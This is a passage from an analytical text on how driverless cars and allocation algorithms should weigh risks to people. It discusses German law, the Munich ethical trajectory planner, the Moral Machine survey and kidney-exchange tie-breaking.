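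Section 1e has another procedure for situations where there is time for a human to decide. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The government's notes to the bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), give the example of using the oncoming lane to pass a crashed vehicle. The car must not carry out an order from the supervisor that would endanger people. This procedure can't be used in the last second before a collision, when the software has to act alone.

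A year later, the transport ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) added detail. One of its rules responds to a Mercedes representative's remark that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of the safety of others, such as pedestrians. Under this rule, if a car can remove a danger to its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank those people below the occupants. In the earlier braking case, a designer who counted the occupant's life ten times as heavily as the pedestrian's would break this rule.

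The rule on occupants doesn't stop a designer from favouring pedestrians. It also leaves unclear what equal rank means when there is one pedestrian and four occupants. An EU regulation of August 2022 contains much the same rule and the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. A German Act of May 2026 amended the decree but left the rule on occupants in force.

### What the law leaves open

Section 1e doesn't settle whether a car may base its decision on the number of people at risk. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, notes that the law contains no explicit ban on "quantitative assessments". The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. A manufacturer can cite the duty to reduce harm if its car steers into one person instead of five. If its car never does so, it can cite human dignity, which most German legal scholars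 read as a strict ban on offsetting lives.

The law also gives no method for combining probabilities. Suppose a car can steer towards one person, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or towards three people, who would each have a 4% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.10 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths would therefore steer towards the one person, while a car programmed to minimise the highest risk to any individual would steer towards the three. Either choice could be described as reducing harm, and neither depends on anyone's age or gender.

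It is also unclear how much property a car should sacrifice to avoid a small risk to life. Suppose that braking carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian, while swerving endangers nobody but does $40,000 of damage. If protecting life takes strict priority over protecting property, the car swerves, at a cost of $40 billion per death avoided. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, which makes removing that risk worth $14.20.

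Section 1e puts life first when *harm* (Schädigung) is unavoidable, but its clause on personal characteristics applies to unavoidable *danger* (Gefährdung). A manufacturer could therefore argue that the priority of life covers only harm that is certain or nearly so. But then the priority would hardly ever apply, which was Huemer's objection to priorities of that kind. The ministry's decree suggests a broader reading, because it requires the car to carry out a "risk weighing" (Risikoabwägung) across all the affected interests, on the basis of Section 1e. The decree gives no exchange rate or threshold for this weighing.

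The ministry's decree sets numbers for some driving rules but only general standards for risks to life. A car must normally stay more than three seconds from a collision with anyone who has the right of way. It must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. If it carries standing passengers, it may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared. Under the general standards, manufacturers must reduce hazards to an "acceptable" level, and the authorities may approve an operating area only if the car doesn't endanger people there significantly more than ordinary local traffic does.

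### Whether parliament should settle it

Kirchmair thinks legislators must fill these gaps. The state has a duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and in his view private companies have no right to decide in advance who will die. He argues that every option needs a justification, even having no rule. With five people ahead and one to the side, a car that never swerves kills five, and a car that chooses at random kills three on average. A car that saves the greater number kills one, and if the law required this, the state would be responsible for that death. If the law has no rule, the manufacturer chooses among these options. Kirchmair doesn't expect manufacturers to raise the matter themselves, because discussing unavoidable deaths is unlikely to help them sell cars.

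He leans towards protecting the larger group, as most people do in surveys. He wants the law to contain numbers because software needs more exact instructions than people do.

His case for that answer is weakest in Germany. He reads Article 2 of the Convention as neither forbidding nor requiring a rule that saves the greater number, and he accepts that other European countries may not share Germany's strict view of human dignity. If the Basic Law forbids offsetting, the German parliament can't require such a rule just because the Convention allows it. Parliament could still write the prohibition into the Road Traffic Act, so manufacturers would at least know what to program.

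In its notes to the Bundestag bill, the government argued that any attempt to cover every individual dilemma in law would leave gaps, and that a general rule was a better framework for programming. This is a good argument against a statute that lists crashes one by one. It doesn't explain why the law has no rule on whether to count the people at risk, because "minimise expected deaths" and "never count people" are both as general as the ban on weighting by age.

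There are better reasons to wait. The Ethics Commission had failed to agree, and a law that ordered cars to steer into the smaller group would invite a challenge based on the 2006 judgment. Cars also can't reliably predict who would survive a collision, so an exact rule might depend on very poor estimates. Kriebitz and colleagues, including Christoph Lütge, who had sat on the commission, think the Act deals badly with unavoidable accidents, but they see it as a cautious first step that parliament will later amend. The projects that CMS lists are still pilots, including driverless shuttles in the Darmstadt region and trials in Hamburg by Volkswagen's ride-pooling company, Moia. With so few cars on the road, a case where a car must hit either five people or one may not arise for years.

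Manufacturers have to program how a car will respond in a crash. Under the ministry's decree, they must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority access to their software and algorithms on request. Its officials could therefore find out which way a car would steer, but they could not determine from the Act or the decree whether to accept that choice.

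## A driving algorithm that distributes risk among road users

Engineers were proposing ways to weigh risks before Germany's Ethics Commission met. In 2014 Noah Goodall argued that driverless cars would sometimes crash even if every sensor and program worked perfectly, and that some of their decisions before a crash would be partly moral. He proposed developing the software in three phases. In the first, engineers would write explicit rules that most people accept, such as preferring an injury to a death. In the second, the software would use machine learning to pick up subtler judgements from people. In the third, it would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language. By 2016 he was treating the subject as risk management.

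### Google's table of bad events

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent Google applied for in 2012, describes a driverless car waiting behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car could see the light better from the left lane, but moving there has risks. The car calculates a penalty for each bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability.

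| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Disrupting a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |
| Losing the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
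| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

If the car plans to go straight, the penalties for changing lanes add up to 8 points. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. The net score of 22 is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If it plans to turn right, the penalties add up to 58 points and it stays in its lane.

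Some of the table's ratios are odd. Hitting a pedestrian counts as much as disrupting 2,000 right turns, so the car would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting someone to avoid disrupting its turn. Teller and Lombrozo present the figures as illustrations, and the patent doesn't show that any car used them. They say the pedestrian's number is high because hitting a pedestrian is worse than hitting another vehicle, which explains why the number is higher but not why it is so much higher. They also suggest that a crash with a police car or an ambulance might have a higher magnitude than one with an ordinary vehicle.

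### Estimating each person's risk

Google's method adds all the penalties into one total, regardless of who bears them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, presents a planner that calculates a separate risk for each road user and then scores how those risks are distributed.

Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds, varying the car's speed and its position on the road. It estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user, sets aside the paths that break its limits, and scores the rest. The car follows the path with the best score until the next round of planning.

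Each risk is an expected harm, which depends partly on the probability of a collision. To estimate that probability, the algorithm uses a neural network to predict where every other road user will be, as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely position. The planner then calculates how likely the car's outline is to overlap theirs.

The harm depends mainly on how suddenly a crash would change a person's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is:

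Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by 2.4 km/h. A second formula turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

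Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, so that H is the probability of a serious injury or worse. The coefficient c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. They used separate coefficients for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, who are hurt more by the same change in speed. A person's risk R on a given path is the collision probability times H, taken at the moment when this product is highest.

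### Sharing out the risk

The planner scores the distribution of risk with four terms. For n road users they are:

- **average risk:** J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- **inequality:** J_E = the average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs
- **worst harm:** J_M = (the largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- **responsibility:** J_R = r₁ × R₁ + … + rₙ × Rₙ, where each r is at least 0 and less than 1

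The risk cost is a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

The worst-harm term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, and it ignores how likely the harm is. Each of the first three terms leads to bad decisions when used alone. In one of Geisslinger's hypothetical cases, two people are each certain to suffer the greatest possible harm under the first option. Under the second, one person has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 and the other is safe. A planner that used only the equality term would choose the first option because both people face the same risk.

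The responsibility term reduces the weight on people who caused the danger. If someone's responsibility, r, is 0.4, their risk counts at 60% in the average. Because r is always below 1, everyone's risk counts at least partly. The planner works out where each road user could physically and legally go, and assigns them responsibility for a possible collision outside that area. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility, because their vehicles' mass and speed create more danger.

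Geisslinger and colleagues left the values of r for later research. They acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one fleeing an attacker, although the software may not be able to tell them apart. The planner also ignores age, so it would treat a child who chases a ball into the road like an adult who does the same.

The last element is a cap on acceptable risk. If at least one path keeps the risks below the cap, the car must choose such a path, and the planner combines the risk cost with delay and comfort in a larger weighted sum. A threshold needs a second rule for cases where no action satisfies it, so if every path exceeds the cap, the planner ignores delay and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone.

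In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no cap on risk, because the penalty for driving slowly kept growing, but it stayed behind when risk was capped at 1 in 10 million.

### How the weights change the path

Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight in their first tests and said that society should eventually choose the weights. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) took weights from an online survey. Averaged answers from 247 people produced weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm. About 80% of these respondents were men, most were German, and their answers varied widely.

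A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and a truck. On path A, which runs close to the cyclist, the cyclist has a 50% chance of suffering a harm of 1.0 and the car's occupant is safe. On path B, each of them has a 50% chance of suffering a harm of 0.6. (The numbers are from another of Geisslinger's hypothetical cases, and are far higher than in normal driving.) With γ set to 1 and nobody responsible, the costs are:

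| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Inequality | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst harm | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cost if only average risk counts | **0.25** | 0.30 |
| Cost with the survey weights | 0.54 | **0.37** |

A planner that minimises average risk takes path A, close to the cyclist, while one that uses the survey weights takes path B. If the other two weights are equal, the car chooses path A only when average risk has more than 90% of the total weight.

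Equal weights can even make the planner choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.10 on both of two paths, the occupant's is 0.02 on the first and 0.06 on the second, and the worst harm is the same on both. The second path raises average risk from 0.06 to 0.08 but halves the inequality, from 0.08 to 0.04, so the planner chooses it under equal weights. Under the survey weights, it chooses the first path.

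Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for increasing equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Here, that means raising the safest person's risk while nobody else becomes safer. When the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, a small increase of this kind lowers the formula's total cost. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the responsibility term so that endangering a responsible person for no benefit would never lower the cost, but the equality term can undo that safeguard.

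### Results against a selfish planner

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios on CommonRoad, a simulation platform. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers had built others to be dangerous. He compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only its own car's risk, and with a baseline that left risk out of its cost function. He also ran versions that used a single principle.

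The results below are the total harm in all the simulated crashes. The figures for people in other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Car's occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
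| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The planner with survey weights caused 56% less harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. Total harm fell by only 2% because harm to other people increased. About two-thirds of that increase fell on people in other vehicles, although Geisslinger describes harm shifting from vulnerable road users to the driverless car.

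Most of the benefit came simply from counting everyone's risk. Compared with the planner that used only average risk, the one using the survey weights reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by another 0.08 units but increased harm to everyone else by 0.39. A difference that small may be due to chance, since there were few crashes. Minimising only the worst harm did almost as badly as ignoring risk, presumably because it disregards probability. Survey respondents nevertheless gave that principle more than a third of the weight.

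The earlier test with equal weights gave weaker evidence that the algorithm protects pedestrians and cyclists. Their highest estimated risks were lower than under the selfish planner, but they suffered similar harm in simulated crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model.

The cap reduced total harm much more than the choice between selfish and shared risk did. Total harm fell from 15.21 with no cap to 12.00 with a cap of 1 in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 with a cap of 1 in a million. The other road users in Geisslinger's simulations followed fixed tracks and never reacted to the car, so slowing down could itself cause a crash. For the same reason, he couldn't test the responsibility term. In February 2023 the university said it had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in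 its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Value judgements inside the estimates

The ethical calculations more than doubled the planner's computing time per path, but scoring the distribution of risk took only about 0.1% of the extra time. Estimating probabilities and harms took most of the rest, and these estimates also contain value judgements.

Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a life-long disability. But because H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, a crash that is certain to cause a serious injury gets the same score as one that is certain to kill. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death about 9.5 times as highly as preventing a serious injury. The harm model also leaves out property, in line with the priority German law gives to human life, and it leaves out animals.

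In the US crash data, a hit on the driver's side of a car causes more harm on average, because someone is always sitting there, while the passenger seat may be empty. A planner that used this difference would favour hitting other cars on the passenger side. Geisslinger and colleagues made their model treat both sides the same, which protects passengers but makes the harm estimate less accurate on average.

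Geisslinger chose the exponent γ by experiment to bring the worst-harm term into roughly the same range as the others, since that term isn't multiplied by a small probability. γ also determines how much more a large harm counts than a small one. If γ is 1, a harm of 0.8 counts twice as much as a harm of 0.4. If γ is 10, the larger harm counts 1,024 times as much.

Averaging also has the side effect of making one person's risk count for less when more road users are nearby. Suppose a path gives one pedestrian a risk of 0.01 and nobody else any risk. The average is 0.005 with two road users nearby and 0.0005 with twenty, and the inequality term shrinks in the same proportion. Both terms are traded off against delay and comfort, so they give the pedestrian's safety a tenth as much weight on the busier street. The cap and the worst-harm term don't shrink in this way. Geisslinger and colleagues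 averaged the risks so that the balance between principles would not depend on the number of road users.

The planner calculates risk only for people the car has detected. It accounts for uncertainty about where people will move, but not about whether they are there. A pedestrian the sensors miss has a risk of zero in the formula, whatever the weights. If the sensors are worse at detecting some groups of people, those groups get less protection even though the planner never considers personal characteristics.

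Engineers also have to decide how to handle an uncertain detection. Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that a shape in the road is a person and a 70% chance that it is a plastic bag. It could multiply the expected harm to a person by 0.3, or it could ignore any possibility below 50%, which would give the possible person no weight.

Some researchers account for the consequences of a mistake at the detection stage. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues propose adjusting a laser scanner's range in each direction to the risk of missing something there. They would give priority to pedestrian crossings, because missing a pedestrian has far greater financial consequences than missing a distant vehicle. Designers who use this method place a value on pedestrians before the planner receives any data.

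The Munich planner also estimates everyone's risk from what the car itself knows. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the risk is generally different when estimated from other road users' perspectives, partly because they can't be sure what the car will do. When their planner took this into account, the car drove more cautiously wherever its plans were hard for others to predict.

### Weighting each party's reasons

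Physical risk is only one of the things that people care about on the road. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score paths by how well they satisfy the reasons of each party. Their method checks the paths that another planner proposes. In their example, a car is behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants safety and comfort. The score of a path is:

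S = B × (w₁ × S₁ + w₂ × S₂ + w₃ × S₃)

Each S on the right is one party's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. B, the balance factor, is 1 when the parties have equal weights and 0 if any party has no weight.

With equal weights, the method ranked overtaking illegally with the smallest gap as the best of four paths and staying behind the cyclist as the worst. Other weights put different paths first. The result for the cyclist depends on how the method scores discomfort. It penalises following closely for a long time as well as passing too near, and it averages the score over the whole manoeuvre, so a frightening moment during a quick pass may count for little. The Munich planner would score the same pass by its most dangerous moment.

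The balance factor can't protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and never changes which path the algorithm chooses. At most, the designer can use it to notice that the weights are lopsided.

A companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), uses thresholds to protect each party separately. The car looks for a new path whenever any party's score falls below a minimum. A large gain for the driver can't make up for a cyclist's score below that minimum, although someone still has to choose where to set it.

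### Planners that learn from data

All of these methods assume that the software uses a formula with weights. Many newer planners are neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. Such a network may have millions of parameters, none of which is the weight given to a cyclist's safety, so an engineer can't simply look it up or change it. Geisslinger accepts that this limits his approach. He thinks that requiring companies to disclose their software would work only if people can interpret that software, which rules out black-box networks.

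The objection is weaker for networks that learn by trial and error, because someone has to write the formula they are trained on. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a planner in which a network chooses the car's target speed and position on the road, and a separate layer carries out the manoeuvre. During training, the network receives a penalty based on the probability and severity of collisions for the car and other road users. The penalty follows an earlier formula from Geisslinger's group, and a designer can set weights in it.

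The trained network may still not apply those weights exactly, and changing them requires retraining it. A network trained only on recordings has only implied weights.

### What companies disclose

The Munich group has published its code. Users of TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* can choose between "ethical", "ego" and "standard" settings by changing one word in a command, so anyone can rerun the comparison with the selfish planner.

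Geisslinger reports that many companies, including Waymo and Cruise, have published their safety concepts, largely voluntarily. (Cruise has since stopped running robotaxis.) He doesn't mention any of them publishing a ranking of people, animals and property. He suggests that companies report on ethics in a similar way, but notes that full disclosure could give valuable software to competitors. A company might instead declare the values behind its software without releasing the code.

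Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, holds a later patent with the same title as the 2014 patent (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). The example table in the 2014 patent ranks a pedestrian above any vehicle but has no entry for animals or damaged property. Owning the patent doesn't commit Waymo to using the numbers in that table.

Crash statistics don't reveal a ranking either. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system could reduce the total number of crashes while shifting danger from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. He argues that cars should brake by default in a crash instead of swerving. That rule would be easier to disclose and check than a set of weights, but it also implies weights, as the earlier parked-car case showed.

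Geisslinger also suggests testing cars from the outside, which requires no access to the code. Testers would use situations in which ethical principles conflict. In some of his simulated scenarios, paths based on different principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds, so a tester could see which path a car followed. Regulators would first have to decide which path was right and how far a car could depart from it.

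## Weights taken from public surveys

Geisslinger took his planner's weights from the answers of 247 people. Other researchers have collected many more answers, and some have built systems that use them to decide whom a car should hit or who should get a kidney. In most of their surveys, people see two outcomes and choose the better one. The researchers then fit a statistical model to find the weights that best explain the choices. The choices are stated preferences, like the survey answers behind some estimates of the value of a statistical life, but here people choose what happens to others.

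### The Moral Machine

Researchers at MIT and other universities launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills one group of one to five characters, and if it swerves, it kills another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The groups are drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

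A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth dilemma is completely random. The dilemmas also vary in who dies if the car does nothing, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

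For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated an effect:

effect of age = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

The effect of age was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the shares of decisions that spared each group add up to 1, and visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect of inaction was only 0.06, so visitors let the car stay on course about 53% of the time.

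The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured pedestrians crossing legally and, to a lesser extent, women, athletes and executives. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. When a character appeared alone, visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult, a cat 16 points less often than an adult, and a criminal less often than a dog.

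### What the effects measure

These effects measure how often people prefer one group, not how much more they value it, so they are not the weights that a cost function needs. Suppose every visitor thought that a child's life counted 1% more than an adult's. If nothing else differed, all of them would spare the child, and the effect would be 1, the largest possible. The effect would also be 1 if they all thought that a child's life counted 100 times as much.

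The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. The main analysis left out dilemmas in which both groups were the same age or the same gender. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such dilemmas an equal share of the data would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, but leave the effect of number unchanged. The effect of age would fall to about 0.25, even though respondents' preferences would be the same. If a car used the published effects as weights, its decisions would therefore depend partly on how the survey was designed.

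### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preferences for young people and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for women and for fit people, and a much weaker one for humans over pets. People were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally in countries where the rule of law is weaker, and they favoured executives over homeless people more strongly in countries where incomes are more unequal.

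Respondents' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences, and none reversed the direction of any preference. Awad and colleagues take the broad agreement as a hopeful sign for common rules. But a car needs a weight for each consideration, so common rules also require agreement on how much each one counts. Spain is in the Western cluster and France in the Southern, so a manufacturer that followed local opinion might have to change a car's weights at the border.

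### From answers to a voting rule

Awad originally described the experiment as purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). But he was also on a team that used the same data to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that a machine can decide ethical dilemmas by combining people's opinions, even though philosophers don't agree on the right principles. Their method has four steps:

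1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a set of weights to each voter's choices.
3. Average the weights across all voters.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The data came from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, who had made 18.3 million comparisons. The team described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men or female doctors it involved, whether they were passengers, and the total number of characters. An outcome's score for a voter is a weighted sum of these numbers. The model assumes that the voter chooses outcome X over outcome Z with probability

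Φ(score of X − score of Z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if X is ahead by 1, it is 84%. The fitted weights are the ones that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this method doesn't need to specify a voting rule, even though different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. In their model, if X has a higher average score than Z, then any ranking that puts X above Z is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The highest-scoring outcome therefore wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the car only has to calculate a few scores, which it can do in a split second.

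The proof applies after the weights are averaged, and averaging can change the result. Suppose two voters each score X higher than Z by 1, while a third scores Z higher by 2.5. On average, Z is ahead by about 0.17, so the car chooses Z. But if the three voted according to their own models, X would get 56% of the votes on average. In this model, voters with very predictable choices have large weights, which gives them more influence on the average.

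The averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the individual models may still have been inaccurate, because each voter had made only about 14 comparisons. When the team simulated voters, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

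Noothigattu and colleagues reply that later methods can improve each voter's model by using other voters' data. They also point to a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters in that project were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. For cars, the team would use the voting rule only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle it.

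### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type. Two patients can swap donors if each one's donor suits the other. An algorithm searches a pool of these patient-donor pairs for the best set of swaps, including cycles of three or four pairs. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) notes that most exchanges give weights to possible transplants, and that a committee often sets these weights in an opaque way. The paper tests whether a survey could supply the weights instead.

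They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the question had given age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came second and general health third. Having dependents was well behind, with 18 mentions in favour and 5 against. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values:

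- 30 or 70 years old
- one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, before diagnosis
- no other major health problem, or skin cancer in remission

Age, drinking habits and cancer history combine into eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs. A second group of 289 people chose who should get a single kidney in each pair. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile. The same patient with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 76.8%, and the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily ranked third. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 56.1%, ahead of a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission, at 43.5%. An old patient could therefore rank above a young one, but only with a large advantage on the other attributes.

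The next step turns these choices into a score for each profile. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe it, the scores are set so that they reproduce the odds of one profile being chosen over another:

probability of choosing A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

If 90% of people choose A over B, A's score is nine times B's. Noothigattu and colleagues call this the main limitation of the study, because a 90% preference for a young patient doesn't mean that society values that patient nine times as much. Like the Moral Machine's effects, the score rises with agreement even if everyone's preference is slight.

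Freedman and colleagues limited the harm the scores could do by using them only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the sets of swaps that achieve it. Suppose one pair has a patient of blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other pairs each have a patient of type B and a donor of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, and the scores decide which. But if one solution saves three patients and another saves two, the algorithm always chooses the one that saves three, whoever the patients are. The number of transplants therefore has strict priority over the profiles. The car's voting rule gives no such priority to the number of people, which is just one of the 23 numbers in its sum.

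When a tie is between two patients, only the order of their scores matters, but the sizes of the scores can matter when more patients are involved. Suppose one set of swaps includes patients with scores of 10 and 1, and another includes two patients who each score 6. The second set has the higher total, 12 to 11. Squaring every score would keep the patients in the same order but give the first set the higher total, 101 to 72. In simulations, however, Freedman and colleagues found that the exact scores made little difference beyond their order.

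The order itself, used to break ties, made a significant difference compared with ignoring the profiles. It mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their pair's blood types. For example, a type O patient can only take a kidney from a type O donor, so one whose donor is type A needs a scarce type O kidney and offers a type A kidney, which fewer patients can take. These patients' chance of a transplant rose or fell substantially with their profile's rank.

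Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores on real patients. They say a real policy would need doctors, patients and policy makers to take part, though they aren't sure of the right mix. Medical training doesn't obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

### Who answered, and about what

The Moral Machine collected answers from people who chose to visit its website, not from a random sample. About 70% of these visitors were men, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reply that they could never have recruited representative samples in so many countries. They also reweighted the American answers to match census figures on age, gender, income and education, which made little difference except to the preference for pedestrians. But reweighting assumes that, for example, a 60-year-old woman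 who visits the website has the same preferences as one who doesn't. Awad and colleagues accept that policy makers shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

A more serious problem for engineers is that the dilemmas contain no uncertainty. Every character is what they appear to be, and everyone in the car's path dies. None of the 39.61 million answers involves a choice like the earlier one between a 10% risk to one person and a 4% risk to each of three. A designer could multiply the survey's weights by the probabilities, but that assumes people regard a 10% risk of death as one-tenth as bad as certain death, which the survey didn't test.

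Awad and colleagues say the certainty was technologically unrealistic but kept the project manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the data lack probabilities and degrees of harm, but they see this as a fault of the survey, not of their method. This is reasonable, since a new survey could include both. However, it would probably need many more questions, and the surveys on the value of a statistical life showed that people find small probabilities hard to think about.

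### When people can choose equal treatment

Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing the young conflicts with Germany's ban on weighing people by personal features. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They don't argue that lawmakers must follow public opinion.

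The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray doubt that the public wants unequal treatment. The Moral Machine made people choose which group to kill and didn't let them say that a car should ignore the difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some of their 2,352 American and British participants the same kind of forced choice and let the others choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people over fewer.

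Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality. In the first two options, respondents read whom the car would kill, but in the third they read only that it would treat lives equally. An equally accurate wording of the third would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested for this in a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

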